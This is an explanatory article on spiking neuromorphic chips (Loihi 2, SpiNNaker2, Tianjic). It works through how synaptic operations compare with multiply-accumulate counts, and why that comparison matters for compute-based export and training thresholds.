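# Spiking neuromorphic processors and performance thresholds based on multiply-accumulate operations

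## How ordinary AI chips and spiking chips compute

A spiking neuromorphic processor is a computer chip that runs a network of artificial neurons and does most of its work when one neuron sends a brief message, called a spike, to others. Prominent examples are Loihi 2 from Intel, SpiNNaker2 from the German company SpiNNcloud and Tianjic from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The chips that train and run today's large AI models instead multiply and add long arrays of numbers on a fixed schedule, usually even where the numbers are zero.

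Ordinary AI chips and spiking chips are both based on a loose analogy with the brain. In *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of AI hardware, Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe spiking computing and ordinary neural networks as two branches of brain-inspired computation. For its export rules, the United States rates AI chips by the number of multiply-and-add steps they could perform each second, while makers of spiking chips usually quote synaptic operations per second. Whether one figure can replace the other depends on what a single neuron does in each kind of chip.

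### One neuron on an ordinary chip

An ordinary artificial neuron receives numbers from other neurons. It multiplies each by a weight, which is the strength that training has given to that connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. For three inputs, Sze and colleagues write this as

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, f is the function and b is a constant that the example below leaves out.

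Let the weights be 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2, and the inputs 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The chip starts a running sum at zero.

- First connection: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the sum becomes 0.48.
- Second connection: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the sum becomes 0.73.
- Third connection: −0.2 × 0.1 = −0.02, and the sum becomes 0.71.

A common choice for f, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the neuron's output is 0.71.

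Each of those lines is one multiply-accumulate (MAC), a multiplication whose result is added to a running sum. Three connections require three MACs. If 1,000 neurons each connect to all 1,000 neurons of the next layer, the layer requires a million MACs, and applying f a thousand times adds little computation by comparison. Training uses the same arithmetic. Its main procedure, backpropagation, passes values backwards through the network to work out how each weight affects the error. Sze and colleagues note that this computation is very similar in form to the forward pass.

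If the third input were zero, the third MAC would add nothing to the sum, but a chip that skips no operations would still perform it. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023), a shared set of benchmarks for brain-inspired computing, calls a count that includes such operations "dense". An "effective" count leaves out every operation with a zero input or a zero weight.

### Bit length, TOPS and peak speed

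A chip stores each number in a fixed count of binary digits, called the bit length. An 8-bit number can take 256 values, and a 16-bit number can take 65,536. Numbers with more bits need bigger multipliers, so designers use fewer bits where the model still works acceptably. The accelerator in *TMA* (2019), for example, takes 8-bit inputs and weights of fewer than 8 bits, and its basic building block completes nine MACs at once. It is fast because many of these blocks work in parallel, which also accounts for most of the speed of AI chips in general.

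Datasheets usually list that speed in TOPS, trillions of operations per second, with each MAC counted as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. A chip with 10,000 MAC units, each completing one MAC per clock cycle, can perform 10 trillion MACs per second at a billion cycles per second, so its datasheet would list 20 TOPS. The figure means little without the bit length, since the same area of silicon can usually hold more 8-bit units than 16-bit ones.

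Twenty TOPS is also a peak, which assumes that every unit has work in every cycle. In practice, units wait for weights to arrive from memory, or a layer is too small to fill them all. If the units of the imaginary chip do useful work in 40% of cycles, the achieved speed is 8 TOPS. Calculating the peak requires only the design, but the achieved speed must be measured because it changes with the model and the software.

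### The same three weights in a spiking neuron

In 1907 Louis Lapicque stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg with a current and timed how long the leg took to twitch. According to *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues, 2021), he concluded that a neuron behaves roughly like a simple circuit with a capacitor and a resistor, in which incoming current builds up charge that slowly leaks away. Engineers who train spiking networks with deep learning methods most often use a simplified version of this circuit, called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron.

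The neuron stores a single number, its potential. In each time step, the chip multiplies the potential by a decay factor slightly below one and adds the weight of every input that has just spiked. If the resulting potential is above a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and the potential resets. The inputs may be other neurons or a sensor such as an event camera, whose pixels send signals only when brightness changes.

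The weights below are again 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2. The decay factor of 0.9 and the threshold of 1 come from a code sample by Eshraghian and colleagues. The potential returns to zero after a spike, as in *Improving Liver Disease Diagnosis with SNNDeep* (2025).

| Time step | Inputs that spike | Potential after decay | Weights added | New potential | Spike sent? | Potential kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
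| 1 | first | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | no | 0.6 |
| 2 | none | 0.54 | none | 0.54 | no | 0.54 |
| 3 | first | 0.486 | 0.6 | 1.086 | yes | 0 |
| 4 | second and third | 0 | 0.5 − 0.2 | 0.3 | no | 0.3 |

In step 3 the first input adds only 0.6, which is not enough by itself to cross the threshold, but the neuron spikes because 0.486 remains from step 1. If the first input's two spikes had come four steps apart instead of two, the potential would have reached only 0.994 and the neuron would not have spiked, so the timing of a spike can carry information.

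The reset varies between designs. Eshraghian and colleagues prefer to subtract the threshold in the following step because, in their experience, a reset of this general type can make networks more accurate. Under their basic formula, the example would end at 0.277 instead of 0.3, with the same spikes and amount of work.

One round of updates is called a time step, and T is the number of time steps a network needs to produce one answer. In the example, T is four. A chip can run these updates far faster than biology does. *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2*, Intel's technical brief on its own chip, gives a minimum time step of under 200 nanoseconds across the whole chip, or more than five million time steps per second.

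A synaptic operation is the work done when one spike passes through one connection. Here the first input spikes twice and the other two spike once each, and each input has one connection to the neuron, so the total is four. *SPEAR* (2025), which describes a way to shrink spiking networks, counts operations across a whole network the same way, by multiplying each neuron's spikes by the number of its outgoing connections and adding up the results. None of the four operations needs a multiplication, because a spike stands for the number one and one times a weight is the weight. The chip reads the weight from memory and adds it to the potential. Engineers call this addition an accumulate.

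The activity rate, s, is the average share of neurons that spike in one time step. For the three input neurons it is one third, because they spiked four times out of a possible twelve. Yik and colleagues report the complement, activation sparsity, which would be two thirds. A chip that did not skip silent neurons would have performed all twelve operations.

### Work that goes on without spikes

Step 2 of the example contains no synaptic operations, but lowering the potential from 0.6 to 0.54 still took a multiplication. The decay and the threshold check are computed for each neuron rather than for each connection, so a count of synaptic operations leaves them out. *BrainFreeze*, a design study for a superconducting neuromorphic system, equates the neuron computation with about five ordinary arithmetic operations on IBM's TrueNorth and the first Loihi, and about 13 on the first SpiNNaker.

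Some commercial chips avoid the multiplication by leaving out the leak. Eshraghian and colleagues give SynSense's Speck and Xylo and BrainChip's Akida as examples. Without the leak, an event from ten seconds ago weighs as much as an event from one second ago.

The importance of neuron updates depends on the layer's size and how active it is. *Modeling and Optimizing Performance Bottlenecks for Neuromorphic Accelerators* (2025) analyzes this for a layer of N neurons that receives input from another N. The number of synaptic operations in a step is N² times the activity rate times the share of connections that the network keeps. The count of neuron updates rests on the generous assumption that a neuron needs one only if at least one spike reaches it.

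Put in N = 1,000, an activity rate of 10% and half of the connections. The step costs 50,000 synaptic operations, against a million for the dense layer. Practically every neuron hears from somebody, so there are also 1,000 updates, a small addition. Now cut the activity to 1% and the connections to a tenth. Synaptic operations fall to 1,000, but about 650 neurons still need an update. At that point further silence saves less than the count of synaptic operations suggests, and the bottleneck may shift to the updates or to the traffic of messages between neurons. (These are figures for a single time step, too. A spiking network that needs several for an answer pays for each of them.)

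### Spikes that carry a number

The first Loihi could send only all-or-nothing spikes. Loihi 2 can also send graded spikes, which carry a whole number. The number can be up to 32 bits wide, though Intel says eight bits are typical. The chip multiplies this number by the weight of each connection the spike passes through. If the first input in the example sent a graded spike of value 3, the neuron would have to compute 3 × 0.6 and add 1.8 to its potential.

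If spikes can take values other than all-or-nothing, the chip performs a multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) when one arrives. It still does no work when there are no spikes, but it no longer avoids multiplication. Yik and colleagues likewise count a synaptic operation as an accumulate if the signal is all-or-nothing, and as a MAC if the signal can take other values. A figure in synaptic operations per second therefore doesn't show which kind of arithmetic the chip performed unless the manufacturer also states what sort of spikes it used.

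### Other chips called neuromorphic

The word "neuromorphic" covers much more than spiking chips. Carver Mead, an engineer at Caltech, introduced it in the 1980s for circuits whose physics imitates that of nerve cells. Furber (2023) recounts in *Digital neuromorphic technology* that Mead's group had noticed that the equations for ions flowing in a neuron resemble those for current in a transistor that is barely switched on. Later designers borrowed from the brain at a higher level and solved the neuron's equations with digital hardware or software. Furber, who works on digital designs, says they can use the most advanced manufacturing and behave repeatably, but he concedes that analog circuits have an intrinsic energy advantage.

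Spiking chips can be analog or digital. Of the large spiking systems that *BrainFreeze* compares, BrainScaleS and Neurogrid are analog, while TrueNorth, SpiNNaker and Loihi are digital. Loihi 2, SpiNNaker2 and Tianjic are also digital.

Analog in-memory chips are easy to confuse with spiking chips because papers on both often begin by discussing the brain. An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which is how easily current flows through it. When a voltage representing the input is applied, the current through the cell equals the voltage times the conductance, and currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. The chip therefore performs MACs without needing spikes. *2D Materials Powering Neuromorphic Intelligence* uses "neuromorphic" largely in this sense, with memristors (resistors that remember past current) as key building blocks. These devices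 are less mature than conventional transistors. In *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024), Sabina Spiga observes that today's large-scale neuromorphic systems all rely on conventional transistor technology.

The border between ordinary AI chips and neuromorphic ones is unsettled. IBM's NorthPole speeds up neural networks with ideas taken from the brain, but *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) leaves the chip out of its timeline of the field because neurons are not the chip's core computing units. That test is sensible for counting operations, since a chip that multiplies and adds for every connection has a MAC rate, whatever inspired its layout. Operations are harder to count on chips whose work depends on spikes.

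### Limits on chips and limits on training

Rules on AI use counts of operations in two ways. Some limit a chip's speed in operations per second, which an official can check against a datasheet before the chip is used. The US export rule is of this type. Its score, total processing performance, combines a chip's peak MAC rate with its bit length. Other rules place duties on a developer when the total number of operations used to train a model exceeds a set threshold, regardless of the hardware or the time taken. That total depends on how many chips are used and for how long, as well as on their speed, so slow chips can still complete a large training run. At its achieved 8 TOPS, the imaginary chip from earlier performs about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations in a day. A thousand of them would perform about 7 × 10²² in a hundred days, as would a hundred of them in a thousand days.

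Spiking chips raise a problem for the speed limit in particular, because a chip might be useful for large models and still score low. The example neuron needed four additions, where a dense count would have listed twelve operations. If a designer could rely on that large a share of inputs staying silent, or a much larger one, a chip with little arithmetic hardware and a low peak speed might do work that would otherwise need a far larger chip. For this to hold for language models, enough inputs must stay silent in networks that large and busy to save operations even after counting the repeated time steps and neuron updates. The chip must also have enough memory to hold the model, and there must be a way to train it.

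## What happens inside Loihi 2, SpiNNaker2 and Tianjic

Loihi 2, SpiNNaker2 and Tianjic each spread a network over more than a hundred small cores, and each core stores the weights of the connections that lead to its own neurons. A spike is therefore a short message between cores that identifies the neuron that sent it. The receiving core looks up the weights for that neuron and adds them to running totals. Loihi 2 adds the weights in dedicated circuits, SpiNNaker2 usually runs a program on a conventional processor core, and Tianjic uses the same multipliers and adders for spikes and for the numerical values in ordinary neural networks. These choices determine how much of each chip goes idle when there are no spikes, and how much of it has a MAC rate that an official could look up.

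### A spike's path through Loihi 2

Intel introduced Loihi 2 in 2021 as a research chip. It has up to 128 neuron cores in an 8-by-16 grid, plus six small conventional processors that configure networks and convert incoming and outgoing data. Published core counts differ slightly. *Efficient Video and Audio processing with Loihi 2* (2023) gives 126 or 128, depending on the chip's revision, and *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) gives 120.

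Suppose the first input neuron from the earlier example, whose connection has a weight of 0.6, sits on a different core from the neuron it connects to. According to *Event-driven Robust Fitting on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025), Loihi 2 uses eight-bit weights. If a programmer multiplies every value by 128 and rounds, the weight becomes 77 and the threshold of 1 becomes 128. The spike then travels as follows.

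1. The input neuron crosses its threshold, and its core sends a message into the network that links the cores. The message moves along one axis of the grid until it reaches the right row or column, then along the other.
2. The receiving core uses the message to find a list of weights, one for each connection from that input neuron to a neuron on this core.
3. The core reads each weight from its own memory and adds it to the total for the neuron at the other end. Here it adds 77. With a graded spike, this step is a MAC.
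4. In the next time step, the receiving neuron's program takes the total, updates the potential and compares it with the threshold.

A core does the third and fourth of these jobs at the same time. Orchard, Frady and colleagues (2021) explain in *Efficient Neuromorphic Signal Processing with Loihi 2* that the neurons update with the totals from the previous time step while incoming weights accumulate for the next one. This adds a delay that the earlier example left out, so the neuron that spiked in step 3 would spike in step 4 on the chip. A signal crossing twenty layers needs about twenty steps.

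Orchard and colleagues write the standard neuron of the Loihi family as three lines:

a[t] = Σ wⱼ sⱼ[t−1]

u[t] = λᵤ u[t−1] + a[t]

v[t] = λᵥ v[t−1] + u[t]

Here sⱼ is 1 if input j spiked in the previous step and 0 otherwise, and a is the sum of the weights of the inputs that spiked. The neuron's current, u, and its potential, v, each decay by their own factor λ. The example neuron is the special case where λᵤ is zero, so its current does not carry over to the next step.

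Only the first line depends on spikes. The other two take two multiplications and two additions per neuron in every step. The first Loihi fixed this model in hardware. Loihi 2 runs it as a short program, and users can write a different one using instructions for adding, multiplying, comparing and branching. A core can hold up to 8,192 neurons if their programs need little memory.

### What Loihi 2 does in silence

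The neuron cores have no shared clock. Their circuits are asynchronous, meaning that each one acts when its input arrives. If no neuron spikes, no messages cross the chip and no core reads a weight.

Neuron updates and coordination between cores continue. Each time step ends with what Intel calls a "barrier synchronization", which delays the next step until every core has finished the current one. One crowded core can therefore slow down the whole chip, even when the other cores have almost nothing to do. Loihi 2's routers have circuits that speed up this procedure, which the cores handled themselves on the first Loihi.

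Orchard and colleagues tested how much computation silent neurons save on a vision task. Their network estimated how objects and background moved across an event camera's view in three indoor flight recordings. It needed 93 times fewer synaptic operations than EV-FlowNet, an ordinary neural network for the same task, and its average error was lower on all three recordings (0.83 against 1.03 on the first). Each neuron update took four MACs, more than a synaptic operation, but there were far fewer updates.

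The factor of 93 comes partly from the network having over ten times fewer connections, so sparse activity accounts for a factor of about nine at most. All of this ran on emulated hardware, before results from the chip itself were available. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) later used a single physical chip. Its algorithm describes an image with as few active neurons as possible by letting neurons that represent similar patterns suppress each other.

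### Memory sets the size of a Loihi 2 network

Intel made Loihi 2 using a pre-production version of its Intel 4 process. The die measures 31 mm², about half the area of the first Loihi, and contains 2.3 billion transistors. Its 128 neuron cores measure 0.21 mm² each and take up about 27 mm² of the die.

Each Loihi 2 core has 192 KB of memory, or about 24 MB across the chip, and the chip has no external memory. Intel gives a maximum of 120 million synapses per chip, but each core can use at most 128 KB for synapses, which leaves about one bit per synapse at that maximum. With eight-bit weights, the same memory holds about 17 million separate values.

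Compression helps when a network's weights follow a pattern. For example, many image networks apply one small grid of weights at every position. Loihi 2 stores such a grid once per core and works out the connections as spikes arrive. Compression doesn't help a network whose weights are all different. As Intel acknowledges, a larger workload then needs more chips, and the technology's cost depends on how much fits on each chip.

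### Hala Point

Intel's largest published Loihi 2 machine is Hala Point, which Intel calls a research prototype. Intel delivered it to Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, in April 2024. Sandia's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* (2024) mentions scientific simulations, equipment for soldiers and medical diagnosis as possible uses.

The machine has 1,152 chips in a chassis the size of a microwave oven and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel says it has 140,544 neuron cores, or 122 per chip, and a capacity of 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Each core has 192 KB of memory, for a total of about 27 GB. The machine could store roughly 18 billion uncompressed eight-bit weights.

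Communication between chips is the weak point. Hala Point can move 16 petabytes per second between memory and circuits and 3.5 petabytes per second between cores, but only 5 terabytes per second between chips, 700 times less than between cores. Congestion on the links between chips had already held back some applications on Pohoiki Springs, a machine with 768 first-generation chips. Loihi 2 reduces this traffic by sending one copy of a spike to a distant chip, which then distributes it to its own cores. Intel says this can increase the effective bandwidth of the links more than tenfold. It still helps to put neurons that exchange many spikes on the same chip.

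Intel gives the machine's speed as over 380 trillion eight-bit synapses and over 240 trillion neuron operations per second. For ordinary neural networks, it gives a speed of 20 quadrillion operations per second and an efficiency of 15 TOPS per watt. The efficiency figure comes from a test with sigma-delta neurons. A sigma-delta neuron computes the same kind of output as an ordinary neuron, but sends only the change in that output, and only when the change is large enough. If the output goes from 0.80 to 0.81 and then to 0.95, the neuron might send nothing after the first change and 0.15 after the second. This can greatly reduce the number of messages for a video in which most of the picture stays still.

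The test network had 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons. Intel kept 10% of the connections, about six billion, and set up the neurons so that 10% were active. About 1% of the original connections were therefore used in a given step. The input was random noise and the network had no task, so the result is evidence about energy and throughput under the conditions Intel chose. It doesn't show whether a useful model would still work with so few connections and so little activity.

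### SpiNNaker2 handles spikes in software

SpiNNaker2 comes from TU Dresden and the University of Manchester, where Furber's group built the first SpiNNaker. TU Dresden (2021) announced SpiNNaker2, which uses a 22 nm process from GlobalFoundries. In *Research on General-Purpose Brain-Inspired Computing Systems*, Qu, Ji and colleagues (2024) group the SpiNNaker chips with conventional processor designs because software does most of the computing.

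SpiNNaker2 has 152 cores. Each contains an Arm Cortex-M4F, a small processor common in embedded electronics, 128 KB of memory, and several accelerators for particular kinds of arithmetic. There is no operating system. Each core sleeps until an event, such as a spike or a timer tick, wakes it to run the same short program again.

When the input neuron from the example spikes on SpiNNaker2, the Arm processor that simulates it creates a packet with a 32-bit key. *SpiNNaker2* (Gonzalez, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes this key as the spiking neuron's identity. The chip's packet router looks up the key in a table and sends a copy of the packet to every core that holds a connection from the neuron. If some of the targets are on neighbouring chips, the router also sends copies there, using the chip's six links to its neighbours. Inside the chip, each stage of the route takes five clock cycles,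 or 12.5 nanoseconds at 400 MHz.

*The SpiNNaker 2 Processing Element Architecture for Hybrid Digital Neuromorphic Computing* (Höppner, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes how the receiving core handles the packet. The packet joins a queue at the core. In the next time step, the program takes each spike from the queue, finds its weights and adds them up. A timer starts each step and triggers the neuron updates, normally once per millisecond to match biological time. When the core has finished, it lowers its voltage and clock speed and sleeps until the next tick.

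A core can save more energy by matching its speed to the length of the queue. Höppner and colleagues tested this on an eight-core test chip by simulating a ring of neuron groups that passed bursts of spikes to one another. Each core simulated 250 neurons with 20,000 connections. A core drew 28.2 milliwatts on average when it adjusted its speed automatically, compared with 71.3 milliwatts when it always ran at full speed.

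Of those 28.2 milliwatts, only 1.3 went to processing synaptic events and 2.6 to neuron updates. The other 24.3 were baseline power, which is what a core draws if it wakes at each tick and goes straight back to sleep. Without any spikes, the core would have saved the 1.3 milliwatts and about two more by staying at its lowest speed, but it would still have used nearly 90% as much power. The load was light, and the preprint is unfinished in places, with drafting notes still in the text, so the exact shares may not carry over to the final chip, but a sleeping core clearly still uses some power.

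### The MAC arrays in SpiNNaker2

Each core also has an array of 64 MAC units. According to TU Dresden's *FAQ* on the platform, the multipliers are eight-bit, and four can combine into one 16-bit unit. A core can therefore complete 64 eight-bit MACs or sixteen 16-bit MACs per clock cycle. The array can multiply matrices or run the layers of an image network, and the Arm processor can do other work while the array runs.

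SpiNNaker2's MAC arrays can be rated like any other AI chip. The chip's 152 cores together complete at most 9,728 eight-bit MACs per cycle. In tests by Höppner and colleagues, the arrays ran layers of well-known image networks 116 to 610 times as fast as the Arm processors, and matrix multiplications 9 to 28 times as fast.

The arrays can also help with spiking networks. *Fast Switching Serial and Parallel Paradigms of SNN Inference* (2024) compares a serial method with a parallel one that uses the arrays. Such matrix hardware gains speed from regular computation but loses some of the savings from skipping silent neurons.

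Höppner and colleagues combined the Arm processor and the MAC array in one experiment, which shows how much published energy figures depend on the way operations are counted. In the experiment, groups of N neurons jointly represented D numbers. To pass those numbers from one group to the next, the Arm processor made D additions for every neuron that had spiked, and the array then performed N × D MACs to turn the numbers into input for the next group. If M neurons had spiked, this took N × D + M × D operations. A direct connection between the groups would have needed M × N synaptic operations for the same result. With 512 neurons, 16 numbers and 50 spikes, for instance, the hardware performs 8,992 operations but is credited with 25,600 synaptic operations.

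Dividing the energy by the direct count gives about 10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per synaptic operation. Dividing it by the number of operations the hardware actually performed gives about 20 for the larger values of D. Both figures leave out baseline power. The published figure for the first Loihi is 24, so SpiNNaker2 uses less than half as much energy per operation by the direct count, but only slightly less by the other.

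Gonzalez and colleagues report a more practical test on a full chip. They trained a network on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for AI, and copied it to 128 SpiNNaker2 cores, where it recognized hand gestures filmed with an event camera. SpiNNaker2 used less energy per time step than an Nvidia A100 when both handled one recording at a time. Its energy per recording did not fall when there were several to process at once, however, and grouping inputs in this way is a standard method of making GPUs more efficient. The advantage therefore applies to a device that must respond immediately to one camera, and less to a data centre with thousands of requests. (The group has also trained small networks on the chip itself.)

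### Large SpiNNaker2 machines

In *SpiNNaker 2* (2019), Mayr, Höppner and Furber planned a machine with ten million cores. The design allows for that many, with an upper limit of 65,000 chips according to *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024). The project went on to build a machine about half as large as planned. Gonzalez and colleagues report that manufacturers had made more than 35,000 chips by January 2024, for a machine with about five million cores.

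Each SpiNNaker2 board holds 48 chips, which connect in a hexagonal pattern that wraps around at the edges, so a packet never has to cross the whole machine. Each chip has 2 GB of external memory. Across 35,000 chips, that is about 70 terabytes, more than 2,500 times as much memory as Hala Point has. External memory is much slower to read than the memory inside a core, so this comparison overstates SpiNNaker2's advantage for programs that often need all their weights. But SpiNNaker2 could store a large model that would not fit on Hala Point.

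SpiNNcloud, which TU Dresden researchers founded to sell the technology, began taking orders for smaller systems in May 2024. TechPowerUp (2024) lists Sandia, the Technical University of Munich and the University of Göttingen among the first customers. A system can have up to 90 boards and 656,640 cores, according to heise online's *Neuromorphic supercomputer SpiNNaker 2 can be rented in the cloud*. The provider claims it can perform up to 0.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

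That claim is hard to reconcile with the speed of the MAC arrays. At 400 MHz, counting each MAC as two operations, all the arrays in such a system would reach about 0.034 quintillion operations per second, roughly a ninth of the advertised speed. The provider must have included other circuits or counted operations differently, perhaps by including those that a sparse network skips.

### Tianjic switches between two kinds of neuron

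Researchers at Tsinghua University designed Tianjic to serve two research communities whose models normally need different hardware. In *Tianjic*, Deng, Wang and colleagues present the chip as a bridge between spiking computation and computation with continuous values. The 28 nm chip measures 3.8 by 3.8 millimetres and has a grid of 156 cores, each with about 22 KB of memory, for a total of about 3.4 MB.

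The blocks of a core are named after parts of a nerve cell. A spike from another core arrives as a packet and goes into a buffer called the axon. The dendrite, which has multipliers and accumulators, combines the input with weights from adjacent memory. The soma stores the neuron's potential, applies the leak and compares the result with the threshold. If the neuron spikes, a router sends a packet to the next core. *Brain-inspired global-local learning incorporated with neuromorphic computing* (2020) notes that one spike can go to several cores.

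In ordinary mode, the packet contains a number instead of a spike. The dendrite multiplies it by the weights, and the soma applies a function such as ReLU. Both modes use most of the same hardware, including a parameter that serves as the constant b in ordinary mode and as the leak in spiking mode. Different cores can work in different modes at the same time, so one part of a network can spike while another sends numbers.

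Tianjic has a conventional 300 MHz clock. Its cores alternate between computing and idling in fixed phases, whereas the neuron cores of Loihi 2 respond to events as they arrive. When fewer neurons spike, Tianjic sends fewer packets and does less of the work they trigger, but its cores still cycle through the same phases.

Höppner and colleagues cite two efficiency figures for Tianjic, 1,278 billion operations per second per watt in ordinary networks and 649 billion synaptic operations per second per watt in spiking ones. At two operations per MAC, the first equals 639 billion MACs per second per watt. The two modes thus seem to use almost the same energy per connection, which is plausible for a chip that uses the same block for both. Any energy saving from spikes on Tianjic would then have to come from skipping connections.

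### The bicycle

In 2019 the Tsinghua group put a single Tianjic chip on an unmanned bicycle. The bicycle balanced itself, rode over a speed bump, and changed speed and direction in response to spoken commands. In a second scenario, it followed a moving person and steered around obstacles. The chip typically ran at 0.9 volts and used about 400 milliwatts.

Several networks of different kinds ran on the chip at once, each on its own set of cores. Another small network, which the designers call a neural state machine, kept track of what the bicycle was doing and switched it to a new state when the right trigger arrived. This demonstration is good evidence for the designers' main claim that spiking and ordinary networks can share a chip and cooperate in real time, without a separate processor for each kind.

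They also hoped that the chip would encourage progress towards artificial general intelligence, but the bicycle is much weaker evidence of that, because seeing a person, recognizing a few commands and keeping upright all take only small networks. With 3.4 MB of memory, the chip could hold at most about 3.5 million eight-bit weights. The group also built a board with 25 chips, which could hold perhaps 90 million, still a small fraction of what even modest language models use. Because the bicycle used both spiking and non-spiking networks, a successful ride doesn't show how much the spiking ones contributed. A separate 2020 study of learning on Tianjic simulated an extended version of the chip.

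### Published specifications

The table gives each design's speed in its own units, so the figures cannot be used to rank the chips. One is a whole machine's rate divided by its number of chips, and others are rates per clock cycle or per watt.

| | Loihi 2 | SpiNNaker2 | Tianjic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Intel 4, pre-production version | 22 nm | 28 nm |
| Die area | 31 mm² | 8.76 mm² for the eight-core test chip, which is not a guide to the full chip | 14.4 mm² |
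| Cores | up to 128 | 152 | 156 |
| Memory | about 24 MB on the chip | about 19 MB on the chip and 2 GB outside it | about 3.4 MB on the chip |
| Arithmetic units | in each core, circuits for accumulating weights and a programmable neuron engine with multipliers | in each core, 64 eight-bit MAC units and an Arm processor | in each core, multipliers and accumulators that both modes share |
| Clock | none shared by the neuron cores; time steps can be shorter than 200 nanoseconds | 200 to 400 MHz in the design | 300 MHz |
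| Published speed or efficiency | about 330 billion synapses per second per chip, from Hala Point's total | 64 MACs per cycle per core; 1.47 to 1.75 TOPS per watt | 1,278 billion operations or 649 billion synaptic operations per second per watt |
| Test conditions | none stated for the synapse rate; Hala Point's efficiency test used random noise, a tenth of the connections and 10% activity | eight-bit matrix multiplication from local memory on the test chip, with a hardware bug that reduced efficiency | Höppner and colleagues cite the figures without conditions |

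## Why a synaptic operation is not a multiply-accumulate

No constant converts a rate such as Hala Point's 380 trillion synapses per second into MACs per second, because the number of synaptic operations needed to replace one MAC depends on the network the chip is running.

### Counting the operations in one layer

Take a layer with n inputs and m outputs. An ordinary chip that skips nothing performs n × m MACs per answer.

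The spiking version keeps a share c of those n × m connections. In each time step, a share s of the inputs spike, and each spike causes one accumulate for every connection it passes through. The network repeats this for T steps and updates all m output neurons in each of them:

accumulates = s × T × c × n × m

neuron updates = T × m

Let n and m both be 1,000, and let the network keep all its connections, so that c is 1.

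| Layer | Time steps (T) | Activity rate (s) | Spikes per input neuron | Operations on connections | Neuron updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | none | none | 1,000,000 MACs | none |
| Quiet spiking layer | 4 | 10% | 0.4 | 400,000 accumulates | 4,000 |
| Busy spiking layer | 16 | 20% | 3.2 | 3,200,000 accumulates | 16,000 |

The product s × T is the average number of spikes that each input neuron sends before the network produces its output. If the network keeps all its connections, it performs fewer operations than the ordinary layer only when that average is below one. In the busy layer, 80% of the inputs are silent at any moment, but the layer still performs more than three times as many operations as the ordinary layer.

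ReLU can also produce zeros in the ordinary layer's inputs. If half of those inputs are zero and the chip skips them, the layer needs only 500,000 MACs. The quiet spiking layer then saves a fifth of the operations instead of three fifths.

### What a published rate may include

Even for a fixed network, "one synaptic operation" can mean different amounts of work. Graded spikes require an extra multiplication, and the width of the weights also matters. Adding a one-bit weight and adding an eight-bit weight each count as one operation, although the eight-bit addition needs more circuitry and memory.

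The count excludes spike delivery, as it does neuron updates. The quiet layer's inputs send 400 spikes per answer. If the output neurons are spread over ten cores, the chip may have to deliver each spike ten times, for a total of 4,000 deliveries.

Makers also choose among several kinds of rate to report. Suppose a chip runs the quiet layer in one millisecond, at a measured rate of 400 million synaptic operations per second. A dense-equivalent rate counts every operation that an ordinary chip would have needed for the same layer, so the maker can claim a billion MACs per second, or two billion operations per second counting each MAC as two operations, as datasheets usually do. The peak rate assumes that every circuit always has a spike to process.

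The problem is older than today's spiking chips. Builders of neural network hardware in the 1980s and 1990s measured performance in connection updates per second, later renamed synaptic updates per second. They multiplied the number of neurons by the average number of connections per neuron and the number of updates per second. Siemens's MA-16, a non-spiking matrix multiplier from the 1990s, was rated at 800 million MACs per second but 400 million connections per second.

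The gap can be far larger with spikes. In 2013 researchers used Japan's K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons with 10.4 trillion synapses. The machine needed 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity, in which each neuron spiked 4.4 times on average. This works out to about 19 billion synaptic updates per second of computing time if a synapse is counted only when a spike reaches it, but about 4.3 trillion if every synapse is counted once per simulated millisecond.

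Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, complain that makers of neuromorphic hardware have reported results in units as different as synaptic operations per second, joules per answer and spikes per neuron. They also call compute thresholds "inapplicable" to neuromorphic systems, which is too strong for their own example, IBM's NorthPole, because that chip performs ordinary, countable MACs. For a spiking chip, an official could still convert synaptic operations into MACs for one network after learning its T, s and c, but these numbers describe the network and not the chip.

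### NeuroBench keeps the counts apart

NeuroBench has one track for algorithms and another for complete systems. The algorithm track does not depend on the hardware, so a researcher can simulate a spiking network on a GPU while the software counts the operations that a suitable chip would need. This track reports the dense count, effective MACs and effective accumulates separately. The system track measures time and energy on real devices. Its measurements include data preparation, which may run on a separate processor and which benchmarks for conventional hardware usually leave out.

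*The neurobench framework for benchmarking neuromorphic computing algorithms and systems* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the benchmark, includes a task in which networks recognize spoken keywords. The ordinary network processed a whole recording at once and needed 7.85 million effective MACs, out of a dense count of 25.9 million. The spiking network needed only 365,000 accumulates per run, but it ran 200 times per recording, once for every five milliseconds of sound. Although only about 8% of its neurons were active at a time, its total of 73 million accumulates was over nine times the ordinary network's effective count and nearly three times that network's dense count. The spiking network was also less accurate, at 93.5% against 97.1% on the hundred words of the initial training.

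Yik and colleagues argue that the spiking network suits devices that listen continuously. If such a device needed a new answer every five milliseconds, running the ordinary network from scratch each time would take about 1.6 billion MACs per second. The spiking network would still take 73 million accumulates.

Predicting a monkey's fingertip speed from recordings of its brain has this structure. New data arrive 250 times a second, and the spiking network makes one prediction per time step, so it never processes the same input twice. For one of the two monkeys, Yik and colleagues report that the spiking network and an ordinary network predicted equally well. The ordinary network needed 3,836 effective MACs per prediction, while the spiking network needed 276 accumulates.

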